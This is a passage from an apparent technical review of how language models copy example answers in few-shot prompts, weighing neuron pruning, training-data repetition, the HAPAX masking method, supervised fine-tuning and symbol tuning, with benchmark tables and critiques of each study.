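Pruning barely changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama 3 8B's scores changed by at most 0.3 points in each of the four subject groups. GPT-2 Small scores about 25% with or without pruning, the same as guessing among four options, so the results for the smallest models mean little. When a GPT-4 Turbo judge compared Llama 2's answers before and after pruning, it preferred the pruned model's answers 51.5% of the time.

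The clearest downside of pruning was a rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity rose by less than 1.5% in nine of the ten models tested, but in Llama 3 8B it rose 12%, from 5.184 to 5.819. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so Llama 3 8B's loss rose about 7%, from about 1.65 to 1.76.

Ali and colleagues consider this trade-off favourable, which seems fair for the small models. It's harder to accept for Llama 3 8B, which gained one point on the linguistic tasks at four shots but became noticeably worse at predicting text, the task it was trained for. They also ran the retrieval test on Llama-3.1-Instruct instead, so the good score there doesn't show that Llama 3 8B still retrieves well. This model's bad result is only one among ten, but it is the most capable of the ten and the closest to the models people use today.

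### Are they copying neurons?

Pruning the selected neurons improves accuracy and reduces copying errors. It doesn't follow that the neurons' function is to copy.

Their location is one reason for doubt. In three of the eight transformers whose settings Ali and colleagues list, the search chose the first block. An induction circuit needs two layers of attention, so neurons in the first block do their work before any induction head has run. They could affect what the later heads match, but they can't be passing on a copy that an induction head has already made. (The list omits the Llama models, so it's unclear where their pruned neurons are.)

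Ali and colleagues looked directly for a link between the pruned neurons and induction heads. They took the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores in Llama 2 and Llama 3 and used Integrated Gradients to measure how much they contributed to predictions on 100 prompts. After pruning, the average contribution rose slightly, from 0.121 to 0.129 in Llama 2 and from 0.162 to 0.171 in Llama 3. They conclude that pruning leaves the induction heads intact and suppresses neurons that promote copying regardless of context.

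That reading is possible, but the test can't establish it. In the unpruned Llama 2, the 2% of heads with the lowest induction scores had an average contribution of 0.110, close to the 0.121 of the top heads. Because the measure barely separates heads with high induction scores from those with low ones, it is unlikely to show much about how pruning affects induction heads.

The search also worked when Ali and colleagues repeated it with two other proxy tasks, finding antonyms and matching famous people to their languages. With four examples, pruning the neurons found through antonyms raised Bloom 560M's accuracy on linguistic tasks from 51% to 58%, and pruning those found through people and languages raised it to 61%. Vowel counting had raised it from 50% to 59%. Ali and colleagues don't report how much the three sets of neurons overlap. If the sets were the same, that would strongly support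 a general copying mechanism, whereas different sets would suggest that many edits chosen for few-shot accuracy happen to help.

*Breaking Down Bias* (2025) describes pruning neurons that produce biased answers in one scenario, such as a purchase, and comparing them with the neurons found in other scenarios. Distant scenarios, such as bird watching and pottery, shared only about 12% to 13% of these neurons, and pruning became less effective as the contexts grew further apart. The neurons behind copying errors may overlap more across contexts, but someone would have to measure that.

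Another possible explanation is that the pruned neurons interfered with recognising the task, so the model fell back on the example answers. Ali and colleagues extracted task vectors, which encode the task much as the outputs of function-vector heads do, and inserted them into prompts without examples. Vectors from the pruned models worked better than vectors from the originals, which suggests that pruning may have helped the models recognise the task. Reduced copying would then follow from better task recognition, and the name "copying neurons" would refer to an indirect effect of these neurons.

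Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, provide separate evidence that some neurons favour whatever answer the examples suggest. They gave Qwen3-4B worked examples of a false rule, such as a pseudoscientific theory, and asked a question whose answer differs under the false rule and the real one. They looked in the last third of the layers for neurons that became more active when the examples were present and that directly promoted the false answer. They then reset each of these neurons to its value without the examples.

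On 209 groups of questions held out of the search, resetting 5, 20 and 50 neurons shifted the margin between the two answers towards the truth by 0.024, 0.047 and 0.069 respectively. Resetting random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The shifts are small, and Li and colleagues don't claim that these neurons have a unique role. The neurons also support applying a rule, because the false answer doesn't repeat an example. But this design compares the same neuron with and without the examples, which ties its activity to them more directly than the vowel search's average over wrong answers does.

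All of these results come from small models. Ali and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters because of limited computing power, and they say the method still needs validation in models above 100 billion. There is some reason to expect smaller gains at that size, because on the linguistic tasks at four shots, GPT-2 Small gained 10 points and Llama 3 8B gained one.

### Does a neuron have only one job?

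Pruning is safest if each neuron does one thing. For years most researchers thought this was rarely true. They had found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated inputs, and the usual explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. If so, zeroing a neuron to stop one behaviour would disturb others at random.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this picture is largely wrong. Cammarata considers a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect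 "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself".

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says that the 90% figure depends on the thresholds chosen, especially for weak activations. The essay drew both praise and criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch.

Even if the figure is right, it offers limited reassurance about pruning, because zeroing a neuron removes both of its poles. If each pole has one main function, the neuron can still have two. Zeroing also removes the neuron's weak activations. The neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

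A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of the model's neurons had a single kind of role or one that clearly dominated, though some were polysemantic. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues chose the weakest activations afresh as the text changed, so a neuron they switched off at one point could be essential at another. Pruning switches a neuron off everywhere, so their result doesn't show that nine in ten neurons can be deleted. In Llama 3 8B, a different model tested on different texts, Ali and colleagues removed at most 10% of the neurons in one block and the loss rose by 7%, so the model was using those neurons on ordinary text.

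*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the group inneratom-ai (2026), measures how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token to hold the rise in loss at 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, and the largest had to keep 21.5%, or about 286,000. On average, then, a neuron in the largest model has to be kept on roughly one token in five. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% claim.

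In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, studied what a neuron adds to the model's prediction when it fires. They found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

Pruning a neuron to remove one piece of knowledge can also damage unrelated knowledge. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is the same both times, so it appears to have a single function, but the two uses have nothing else in common. Pruning it to make the model forget the hacking tool would also weaken the model's recall of the Gospel. The damage might not be visible, because Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons,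 and that many of them generally have to be changed before the model gets a fact wrong. This redundancy could explain why Ali and colleagues' MMLU scores hardly changed.

The damage also depends on how researchers choose the neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports tests on words with two meanings, such as "match". Removing neurons that respond to the word in either sense harmed both senses equally. Removing neurons that respond to only one sense was 5.5 times more specific for "match" and 12 times more specific for "light". Ali and colleagues scored copying neurons only on prompts where copying was wrong. A similarly selective search could also include prompts where copying is right and spare the neurons active on those prompts.

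Another option is to switch a neuron off only some of the time. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3.2-3B fail at recognising one news topic without affecting the others. Zeroing 30% of the units in a late layer reduced accuracy on the target topic by 93 points, but also reduced it on the other topics by 66. They then zeroed each unit only when its activation was within the range typical of the target topic. Accuracy on the target topic fell just as much, but accuracy on the other topics fell by only 48 points. Perplexity rose from 7.0 to 12.8 with full zeroing and to 8.0 with the restricted version.

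These effect sizes don't apply to Ali and colleagues' method, because Haider and colleagues zeroed components of the vector that passes between layers, not feed-forward neurons, and 30% of a layer is a much larger cut than Ali and colleagues made. A restricted edit would help with copying errors only if the neurons' activations differ between correct and incorrect copying, which none of these studies measured.

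Pruning a neuron that is perfectly clean in Cammarata's sense could still be harmful if the neuron's only function is to repeat earlier answers, right or wrong.

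## Training data that teaches a model to copy

Pruning acts on a model that has already learned to copy. If the copying comes from the training data, a developer could change that data instead. The first strong evidence that training data can cause copying came from machine translation, where a small number of faulty sentence pairs made systems return their input untranslated. Those systems, however, copied the source sentence rather than the answer to a worked example.

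### Untranslated sentences in translation data

Ott, Auli and colleagues examined two standard training sets, English–German and English–French, in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). In 1.1% to 2.0% of the sentence pairs, the supposed translation was largely a copy of the source. They counted a pair as a copy if at least half of the distinct words in the two sentences appeared in both. Such pairs get into the data when a web crawler collects partly translated pages.

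The trained English–French system produced copies more often than they appeared in its training data, and the rate depended on how it searched for a translation. Beam search keeps the k most likely partial translations at each step and extends all of them. Copies made up 2.6% of outputs with k = 1, where the system always takes the most likely next token, and 3.5% with k = 20.

A wider search should find better translations, so this result needs explaining. Ott and colleagues looked at the probabilities token by token. The model gave the first word of the source sentence a low probability, close to the real rate of copies in the training data. After about three copied tokens, however, it continued the copy almost with certainty. A proper translation involves a choice at nearly every word, so its probability keeps shrinking. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a copy starts with probability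 0.02 and continues with 0.99 per token, while a good translation starts with 0.5 and continues with 0.8. After 20 tokens their probabilities are

copy: 0.02 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.017

translation: 0.5 × 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 0.007

A narrow beam drops the copy at the first word. A wide beam can keep it long enough for it to win.

Even a model that matched its training data perfectly could copy the source sentence instead of translating it. If 2% of the translations of a sentence are copies and the other 98% are spread evenly over 100 good versions, each good version has a probability of 0.98%, so the copy is the most likely output.

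In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) measured the damage done by larger amounts of copied text. They started with a clean German–English corpus of about 83 million tokens per language and added pairs with the same German sentence on both sides. The table shows BLEU scores for a neural system and an older statistical one.

| Untranslated pairs added, relative to the clean corpus | None | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
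|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural system | 27.2 | 17.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Statistical system | 24.0 | 23.8 | 23.9 | 23.8 | 23.4 | 21.1 |

At 10%, 57% of the neural system's outputs needed fewer edits to match the German source than to match the reference translation. At 20%, 60% of its outputs were exact copies of the source. Pairs with the same English sentence on both sides, which are just as faulty but don't train the system to write German, lowered the score by no more than 0.5 points.

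The training data were not the only cause of copying, though. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) kept the trained models and changed only how an output was chosen. Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples a pool of translations from the model, usually 100 in these tests, and picks the one most similar to the others. A copy may be the most probable sentence, but it doesn't resemble the rest of the pool. When about 10% of the training pairs were copies, beam search returned copies about 50% of the time and minimum Bayes risk decoding less than 10%.

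In practice, few people would accept such noisy data and work around it at decoding time. Müller and Sennrich call the setting artificial because copied pairs are easy to remove. A program can find them by comparing the two sides of each pair. Ott and colleagues cleaned one corpus more broadly by dropping pairs to which a model trained on cleaner text assigned low probability. This cut the corpus from 5.9 million pairs to about 4 million. They also tried discarding finished translations that overlapped too much with the source. Each step greatly reduced the damage from wide beams, and using both worked best.

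Borderline pairs are harder to filter. Khayrallah and Koehn point out that some identical pairs are correct, such as country names that both languages spell the same way, and that near-identical pairs range from useful to useless. But most of these pairs are plainly wrong, and people can find them without knowing anything about the model's internals.

### Repetition in ordinary text

The text used to pretrain a language model contains plenty of repetition, but most of it is correct. An article about a general repeats the general's name, and a program repeats its variable names, so a filter can't treat these repetitions as mistakes.

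They may nevertheless encourage a model to repeat itself when it shouldn't. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, measured repetition in a text of L words by its pairs of neighbouring words:

rep-2 = 1 − (number of different pairs) / (L − 1)

A text's rep-2 score is the share of its adjacent word pairs that repeat an earlier pair. "The cat and the cat sat" has five pairs, four of them different, so its score is 20%. Li and colleagues sorted the text in each of five datasets, including Wikipedia articles, legal opinions and scientific papers, by rep-2 score. They then divided each dataset into six parts of equal length and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

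Sorting by repetition also sorts by subject and style, so this correlation can't isolate the cause. Li and colleagues came closer to isolating it in a second experiment, where they trained on the full datasets but randomly prevented the model from attending to word sequences that occurred more than once in a text. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. The table gives the rep-2 scores of human text and of text that the models generated by always taking the most likely next word.

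| | Wikitext-103 | FreeLaw | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary training | 47.1% | 51.7% | 74.0% |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% |
| Repeated words hidden | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25.2% |

Hiding the repeated words worked far better than hiding random ones, so what the model learns from repetition matters. But hiding repeated words also made the model worse at predicting real text, raising its perplexity on Wikitext-103 from 22.0 to 28.3. Hiding random words raised it to 23.5.

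Li and colleagues then examined 300 repeated word pairs to find out what the model had been using the repetition for. About half the pairs were purely grammatical, and hiding their earlier occurrence from an ordinary model made little difference to its predictions. About a quarter were related to the subject of the text, and hiding the earlier occurrence of these noticeably lowered the probability of the right word. The model had learned the true and useful pattern that a topic mentioned once is likely to come up again.

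The case that repetition in the data is *the* fundamental cause is weaker. ScaleGrad, an earlier training method, lowers the probability of words that have already appeared. It reduced rep-2 on Wikitext-103 to 12.5% with a perplexity of only 24.7, a better trade-off than hiding the words. When Li and colleagues restricted ScaleGrad to repeated words, 19% of the total, rep-2 was 17.5%. With a random 19% of words, it was 23.0%. Targeting repeated words helped, but most of the improvement occurred even when the words were chosen at random.

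*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that a passage's position in the context window during pretraining affected how well a model later continued it. The paper traces some degenerate output to another cause, poor retrieval of memorised text, which can happen without repetition in the training data.

Size alone didn't solve the problem in the models of the time. In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Llama 2 7B had a rep-2 score of 47.8% before fine-tuning and 15.1% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition. When Li and colleagues mixed in 50,000 more-repetitive examples built from Wikipedia, the score was 41.6%. Alpaca differs from Wikipedia text in many other ways, so repetition in the training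 data may not explain the whole difference.

All of this concerns repetition within a single text. Deduplication, a standard step in preparing training data, removes duplicate documents but keeps articles that repeat their subject's name. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) deals with the harm from duplicate documents, which is a separate problem.

### Which texts build the copying heads?

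Perhaps a few unusually repetitive documents are responsible, and a developer could drop those and keep the rest. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested something close to this in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated how much each training sample z contributed to an induction head:

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇s

Here L(z) is the model's loss on the sample, s measures how well the head does induction, and H describes the curvature of the loss. The gradients are taken only with respect to the head's weights. A sample scores high if training on it moves those weights in a direction that strengthens induction.

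The most influential samples were full of repetitive structure: LaTeX, XML, program code, database rows, and junk such as "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues retrained the models with these samples, up to 10% of the total, removed during the period when the heads normally form. The heads developed more slowly, while removing random samples had almost no effect.

The induction heads still developed, and eventually reached about the same strength as before. Induction scores rose even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that period. Nearly all text contains some repetition, which pushes a model towards copying, so removing the worst documents only delays copying.

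Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the reverse and added material for copying. They inserted strings of 20 random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They inserted fewer as training went on and kept total computation fixed. In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers. In the largest, ordinary training produced 12 heads with some copying behaviour, while training with the added strings produced 6.

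The extra copying in the training data didn't make the models better at learning from examples. Scores on standard few-shot benchmarks barely changed, and the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model did best on simple rule-learning tasks. Perplexity on natural text got worse at every model size, going from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest. Part of that decline may have occurred because the random strings replaced some natural text. These results leave open whether a model could manage with much less copying in its training data.

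### Training without a reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* addresses that question with its HAPAX training method. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. HAPAX keeps all of the training text but excludes from the loss any token that an induction head could have predicted.

The rule looks at pairs of neighbouring tokens. HAPAX masks position j if the pair ending there has already occurred in the same context:

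(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some earlier position i

The loss is then the average over the set U of unmasked positions:

Loss = −(1/|U|) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for t in U

In "red fox blue jay red fox", HAPAX masks the second "fox" because "red fox" has occurred before, but not the second "red", because "jay red" is new. The model still reads the masked token and can use it to predict later ones, whereas the experiment by Li and colleagues hid repeated words from the model.

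If the text had ended in "red hen", the last pair would be new and the token would count towards the loss. The loss therefore includes cases where copying the earlier continuation gives the wrong token but excludes cases where it gives the right one, so HAPAX discourages this kind of copying as well as no longer rewarding it.

The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which masked 13.2 billion (31.7%) of those tokens. To test copying, they showed the models 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether the models predicted the 25th. The 66% drop in accuracy mentioned earlier comes from this test at the end of training.

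Masking a third of the tokens also leaves the model a third less to learn from, so the researchers trained a third model with the same number of tokens masked at random. They compared the models after 5,000 of the 19,900 training steps. The ordinary model continued the random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, the randomly masked model 93.5%, and the HAPAX model 13.3%, so the drop came from which tokens were masked rather than how many.

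In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads had induction scores above 80%. In the HAPAX model, only one ever did. Of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of the ordinary model's top ten.

### Can the model still learn from examples?

The researchers gave both models 34 tasks with five examples each. In these tasks, the model has to produce an answer rather than pick it out of the input. They then reran the tasks using only examples whose answers differed from the right one, so any answer repeated from an example was a copying error. The table shows average accuracy.

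| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer absent | HAPAX, answer absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter rules and word length (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level tasks (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

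When the answer was absent, HAPAX did better on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a statistically significant difference. In the standard version, it did better on 13 of 22.

The 26 wins are less impressive than they look, because a model trained not to repeat itself has an advantage in a test where repetition is always wrong. Sentiment classification is the clearest example. In the standard version, the ordinary model scored 64.6% and HAPAX scored 17.4%. When the correct answer was absent from the examples, the ordinary model scored 2.7% and HAPAX scored 36.8%. If the task has only two labels, all five examples in that second version have the label that is wrong for the test item, so the errors are as debatable as those on the prompts that labelled every animal "cat".

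The word-form and translation tasks are better evidence. Their answers seldom recur, so removing them from the examples hardly changes the scores, and HAPAX still does better than the ordinary model. It formed 76.6% of plurals correctly, against 63.9% for the ordinary model, and 78.2% of past tenses, against 55.3%. The researchers' choice of examples can't explain these gains. But the gains don't prove that less copying caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't count how many of the ordinary model's wrong answers matched an example.

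HAPAX models still developed function-vector heads, which the researchers confirmed were important for these tasks. This fits Yin and Steinhardt's results but seems to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that a model's use of context got better or worse along with its induction heads. But Chen and colleagues used the same kind of measure as Olsson and colleagues, the drop in prediction error over the course of a text. Under HAPAX, that measure gets worse during training. When the HAPAX researchers restricted it to tokens that copying can't predict, the HAPAX and standard models no longer differed significantly, which showed that the measure had mostly been picking up copying.

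### What the model lost

The researchers also ran 28 tasks that require the model to extract an answer from the input. The difference between HAPAX and the ordinary model was significant on 24 of them, and HAPAX did worse on 23 of those. When asked for the first of five words, the ordinary model was right 95.6% of the time and HAPAX 17.1%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing at random. The ordinary model correctly found a person's name in a sentence 72.0% of the time, and HAPAX 19.9%.

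HAPAX also made the model worse at general prediction. After 5,000 steps, the validation loss was 2.67 for the ordinary model, 2.70 with random masking and 3.76 with HAPAX. If these are the usual natural-log units, perplexity was about 14 for the ordinary model and 43 for HAPAX. The loss with HAPAX was 41% higher than the ordinary model's, compared with about 7% higher in the worst of the pruned models that Ali and colleagues tested, though the two figures come from different models and texts. Much of ordinary text repeats, and HAPAX had trained its model not to predict repetition.

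This could even be an advantage in free writing, where the HAPAX model was more fluent than the ordinary model. GPT-4o-mini rated 84% of the ordinary model's continuations as not fluent, and in the published samples that model soon repeats itself.

The losses in extraction and prediction result from the masking rule. HAPAX masks the tokens for which copying was right, since these teach the model to copy, whereas filtering the translation data removed pairs in which copying was wrong. Changing the training data can therefore prevent a model from learning to copy, but a rule this broad can't prevent copying errors without also losing useful copies.

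### A stricter mask, and larger models

The researchers suspected that near-matches still gave the model some practice in copying. For example, "National" with a space in front and "National" without one are different tokens, but the model represents them very similarly. A stricter variant, which treats two tokens as the same if the cosine similarity of their input embeddings is above 0.3, masked 52.5% of the training tokens.

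The stricter variant was 89% less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing random sequences. This time, average accuracy on the 34 tasks was also below the ordinary model's, at 10.9% in the standard version and 12.8% with the answer absent. With the answer absent, the stricter variant still did better on 16 of the 26 tasks that showed a significant difference, and it translated words better than either of the other models. But its accuracy at plurals was 23.4%, compared with the ordinary model's 63.9%. The threshold catches many pairs of tokens that are merely similar, so the mask also removes much text unrelated to copying.

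The researchers repeated the main comparison using models with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 52.4 billion tokens. When the answer was absent, HAPAX did better on all 29 tasks that showed a significant difference, averaging 30.3% against 18.4%. It was now slightly ahead in the standard version too, at 25.2% against 23.0%. It still did worse on all 28 extraction tasks, though some of the gaps had narrowed. When the task was to extract the first of five words, HAPAX scored 42.0% against 77.1%.

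The main results come from only one training run at each size, though two further runs at the smaller size, on different hardware, showed the same pattern. Many scores are low in absolute terms, such as 2% for translating Polish words. Larger models may learn to tell useful copying from harmful copying in ways these models can't, in which case masking might bring less benefit or do less damage.

The compute required also limits HAPAX, because the method has to run during pretraining. Each 1-billion-parameter model took about 576 GPU-hours and each 2.8-billion-parameter model about 1,344, which is feasible for a university. Applying HAPAX to an existing large model would require training that model again from the beginning.

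### Changing the heads and keeping the data

Before settling on HAPAX, the researchers tried to suppress the copying heads directly during training, first by penalizing the attention pattern of an induction head. When they measured the pattern on random sequences, the model did not produce it there but still copied in natural text. When they measured it on the training text, the pattern weakened everywhere, but the model learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position and could still copy.

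The researchers then reset the weights of any head whose induction score rose above 0.3. A 160-million-parameter model treated this way had about three times as many strong induction heads as an untreated one. Training stalled when they also reset the optimizer's records for those heads.

These interventions took place while the model was still learning from ordinary text, so they don't show that copying would return in a finished model after pruning. They do suggest that if developers prune a model and then continue training it, the model may learn another way to copy as long as copying helps it predict the text.

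## Supervised fine-tuning against copying errors

Unlike HAPAX, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can start from a finished model. It can probably reduce copying errors if the training prompts cover many tasks and force the model to read the examples. The only direct comparison with pruning, by Ali and colleagues, used a single training task and found no benefit from SFT. Studies with more varied data have had better results, but none compared SFT with pruning on copying errors.

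### What a training step does to a copied answer

For a prompt x with the desired answer y, SFT lowers the loss

L = −log p(y | x)

The model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each possible next token. When the answer is a single token, a training step pushes the right answer's score up with a strength of 1 minus its probability, and pushes every other token's score down with a strength equal to that token's probability.

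In the invented example used earlier, the model answers the "Octopus" prompt with probability 0.40 for 2, 0.10 for 5, and 0.30 for the right answer, 3. The step pushes 3 up with strength 0.70 and pushes 2 and 5 down with strengths 0.40 and 0.10. The more the model favours a copied answer, the harder training pushes it down, and nobody has to find the neurons responsible.

What the model learns from many such steps is less certain. It could learn to count vowels and ignore the examples, to never repeat a number from the prompt, or to work out the rule from the examples. All three would lower the loss on vowel prompts, but only the last would make the model reliably better at other tasks.

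### Fine-tuning on vowel counting alone

Ali and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on vowel counting. They tried three learning rates, three batch sizes and three training lengths (1, 3 or 5 passes through the data), and used the validation set to choose among the 27 combinations. The table shows average accuracy on the linguistic tasks over five random seeds.

| Model | 1 shot | 2 shots | 3 shots | 4 shots |
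|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom 560M | 35% | 42% | 48% | 50% |
| fine-tuned | 34% | 41% | 45% | 50% |
| pruned | 42% | 53% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-2 Small | 16% | 31% | 32% | 37% |
| fine-tuned | 14% | 31% | 32% | 35% |
| pruned | 25% | 44% | 44% | 47% |
| OPT 1.3B | 21% | 30% | 42% | 50% |
| fine-tuned | 20% | 30% | 42% | 50% |
| pruned | 24% | 42% | 52% | 59% |

Fine-tuning left accuracy unchanged in six of the 12 comparisons and lowered it by 1 to 3 points in the other six, while pruning raised it by 3 to 13 points in all 12. For someone who has only vowel-counting data and one of these models, pruning is the better choice.

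The result is much weaker evidence about SFT in general, because every training prompt had the same rule. The models could have learned to count vowels without reading the examples. Ali and colleagues don't report whether the fine-tuned models got better at counting vowels, or how many of their remaining errors were copies. The poor results could mean that the models learned only to count vowels, or that they learned very little.

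The comparison also favours pruning because it uses vowel counting to choose the best version from each method. A fine-tuned model can do better simply by learning to count vowels. Deleting neurons can hardly teach a model to do that, so a pruned model that does better has probably lost something that was interfering, which may help on other tasks too. All three models are also old and small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

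### Does ordinary instruction tuning help?

Instruction tuning is SFT on a broad collection of tasks, usually with an instruction that describes each one. Ali and colleagues compared OPT 1.3B with its instruction-tuned version on five linguistic tasks:

| Model | 1 shot | 2 shots | 3 shots | 4 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 28% | 38% | 49% | 55% |
| Base, pruned | 32% | 48% | 57% | 62% |
| Instruction-tuned | 27% | 39% | 51% | 55% |
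| Instruction-tuned, pruned | 32% | 46% | 57% | 64% |

Instruction tuning changed accuracy by no more than 2 points, and pruning helped models with and without it about equally. Ali and colleagues conclude that copying is inherent to the architecture and doesn't depend on how the model is trained.

The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the two versions share their pretraining as well as their architecture, and it can't separate the effects of each. Yang and colleagues ran their invented-word test on OLMo-2-7B throughout pretraining. Early on, the model favoured the copied answer. By 630 billion tokens it had begun to favour the right one, and the released model gives the copied answer only 21% of the two answers' combined probability. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so the change came from training.

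A more likely explanation is that instruction tuning gives a model little training in using the examples, because the instruction already specifies the task. Instruction tuning may also strengthen some kinds of copying. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) examines small models that write out their arithmetic and then copy a number from it as the final answer. Base models already do this, and instruction tuning strengthened the tendency, raising one Gemma model's copying score from 0.34 to 0.54. This copying is often useful, however, because the working may well contain the right answer.

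### Symbol tuning

A model has to use the examples if the prompt offers no other clue to the task. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) applied this principle in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They took 22 classification datasets for training, removed the instructions, and replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary integers, strings of characters or unrelated words. Each prompt had 2 to 10 examples per class and drew its labels from a pool of about 30,000. The label "foo" could mean a positive review in one prompt and something else in the next, so memorising a meaning for it would not help.

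They used this data to train four versions of Flan-PaLM, Google's instruction-tuned model, with 8 to 540 billion parameters. They then tested the models on 11 other datasets, with four examples per class and symbols that the models hadn't seen in symbol tuning. The table gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Random guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model | Real labels, instructions | Real labels, no instructions | Arbitrary labels, instructions | Arbitrary labels, no instructions |
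|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 62B, longer pretraining | 77.3 → 78.9 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 56.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 62.1 |
| 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Every model improved by 5.5 to 15.8 points with arbitrary labels. With real labels, the larger models improved slightly, but the 8B model lost 6 to 7 points. Wei and colleagues suggest that the 8B model overfitted and stopped using its prior knowledge of the labels' meanings.

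The models also got better at following examples that contradict their prior knowledge. When Wei and colleagues swapped the labels, so that positive reviews were marked "negative", the 540B model's accuracy under the swapped rule rose from 20.7% to 54.7%. Chance on these two-label tasks is 50%, so the model had mostly stopped favouring the labels' usual meanings but had not reliably learned the new ones.

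To test whether extra training of any kind would have helped, Wei and colleagues gave the same models an equal number of further steps on ordinary instruction data. Symbol tuning still did better, though the margin varied. On tasks where the model has to infer an operation on a list of numbers, such as removing the last element, the 8B model scored 19.2% originally, 23.1% with more instruction tuning and 37.4% with symbol tuning. The 62B model with longer pretraining scored 54.7%, 65.0% and 70.2%, so its gain from ordinary instruction data was about two-thirds as large as its gain from symbol tuning.

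Symbol tuning also generally worked better with more datasets. Using only one or two improved accuracy with arbitrary labels but reduced it with real ones. The failure of vowel counting is less surprising given this result, because it is a single task with eight possible answers.

Symbol tuning took little computation by the standards of the time. A thousand steps took 16 minutes on 64 of Google's TPU v4 chips for the 8B model (about 17 chip-hours) and 6 hours on 512 chips for the 540B model (about 3,100 chip-hours). Most of the change came within the first 1,000 to 2,000 steps. Scores on two broad benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, changed by only about a point in the larger models.

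Even so, these results are only indirect evidence about copying errors. Every symbol-tuning prompt contained examples of every class, so the right answer was always among the example answers. The training taught models to choose the right label from the prompt, but it would not have penalized a model for learning to always repeat one of the example labels. On the classification tests, any wrong label is also an example answer, which is the problem described earlier for sentiment prompts with two labels.

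The list tasks are better evidence, because a new list usually needs a new answer. The gains on these tasks suggest that symbol tuning didn't simply teach models to repeat labels. But Wei and colleagues didn't count how many wrong answers matched an example's answer, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from less copying.

### Training that requires a new answer

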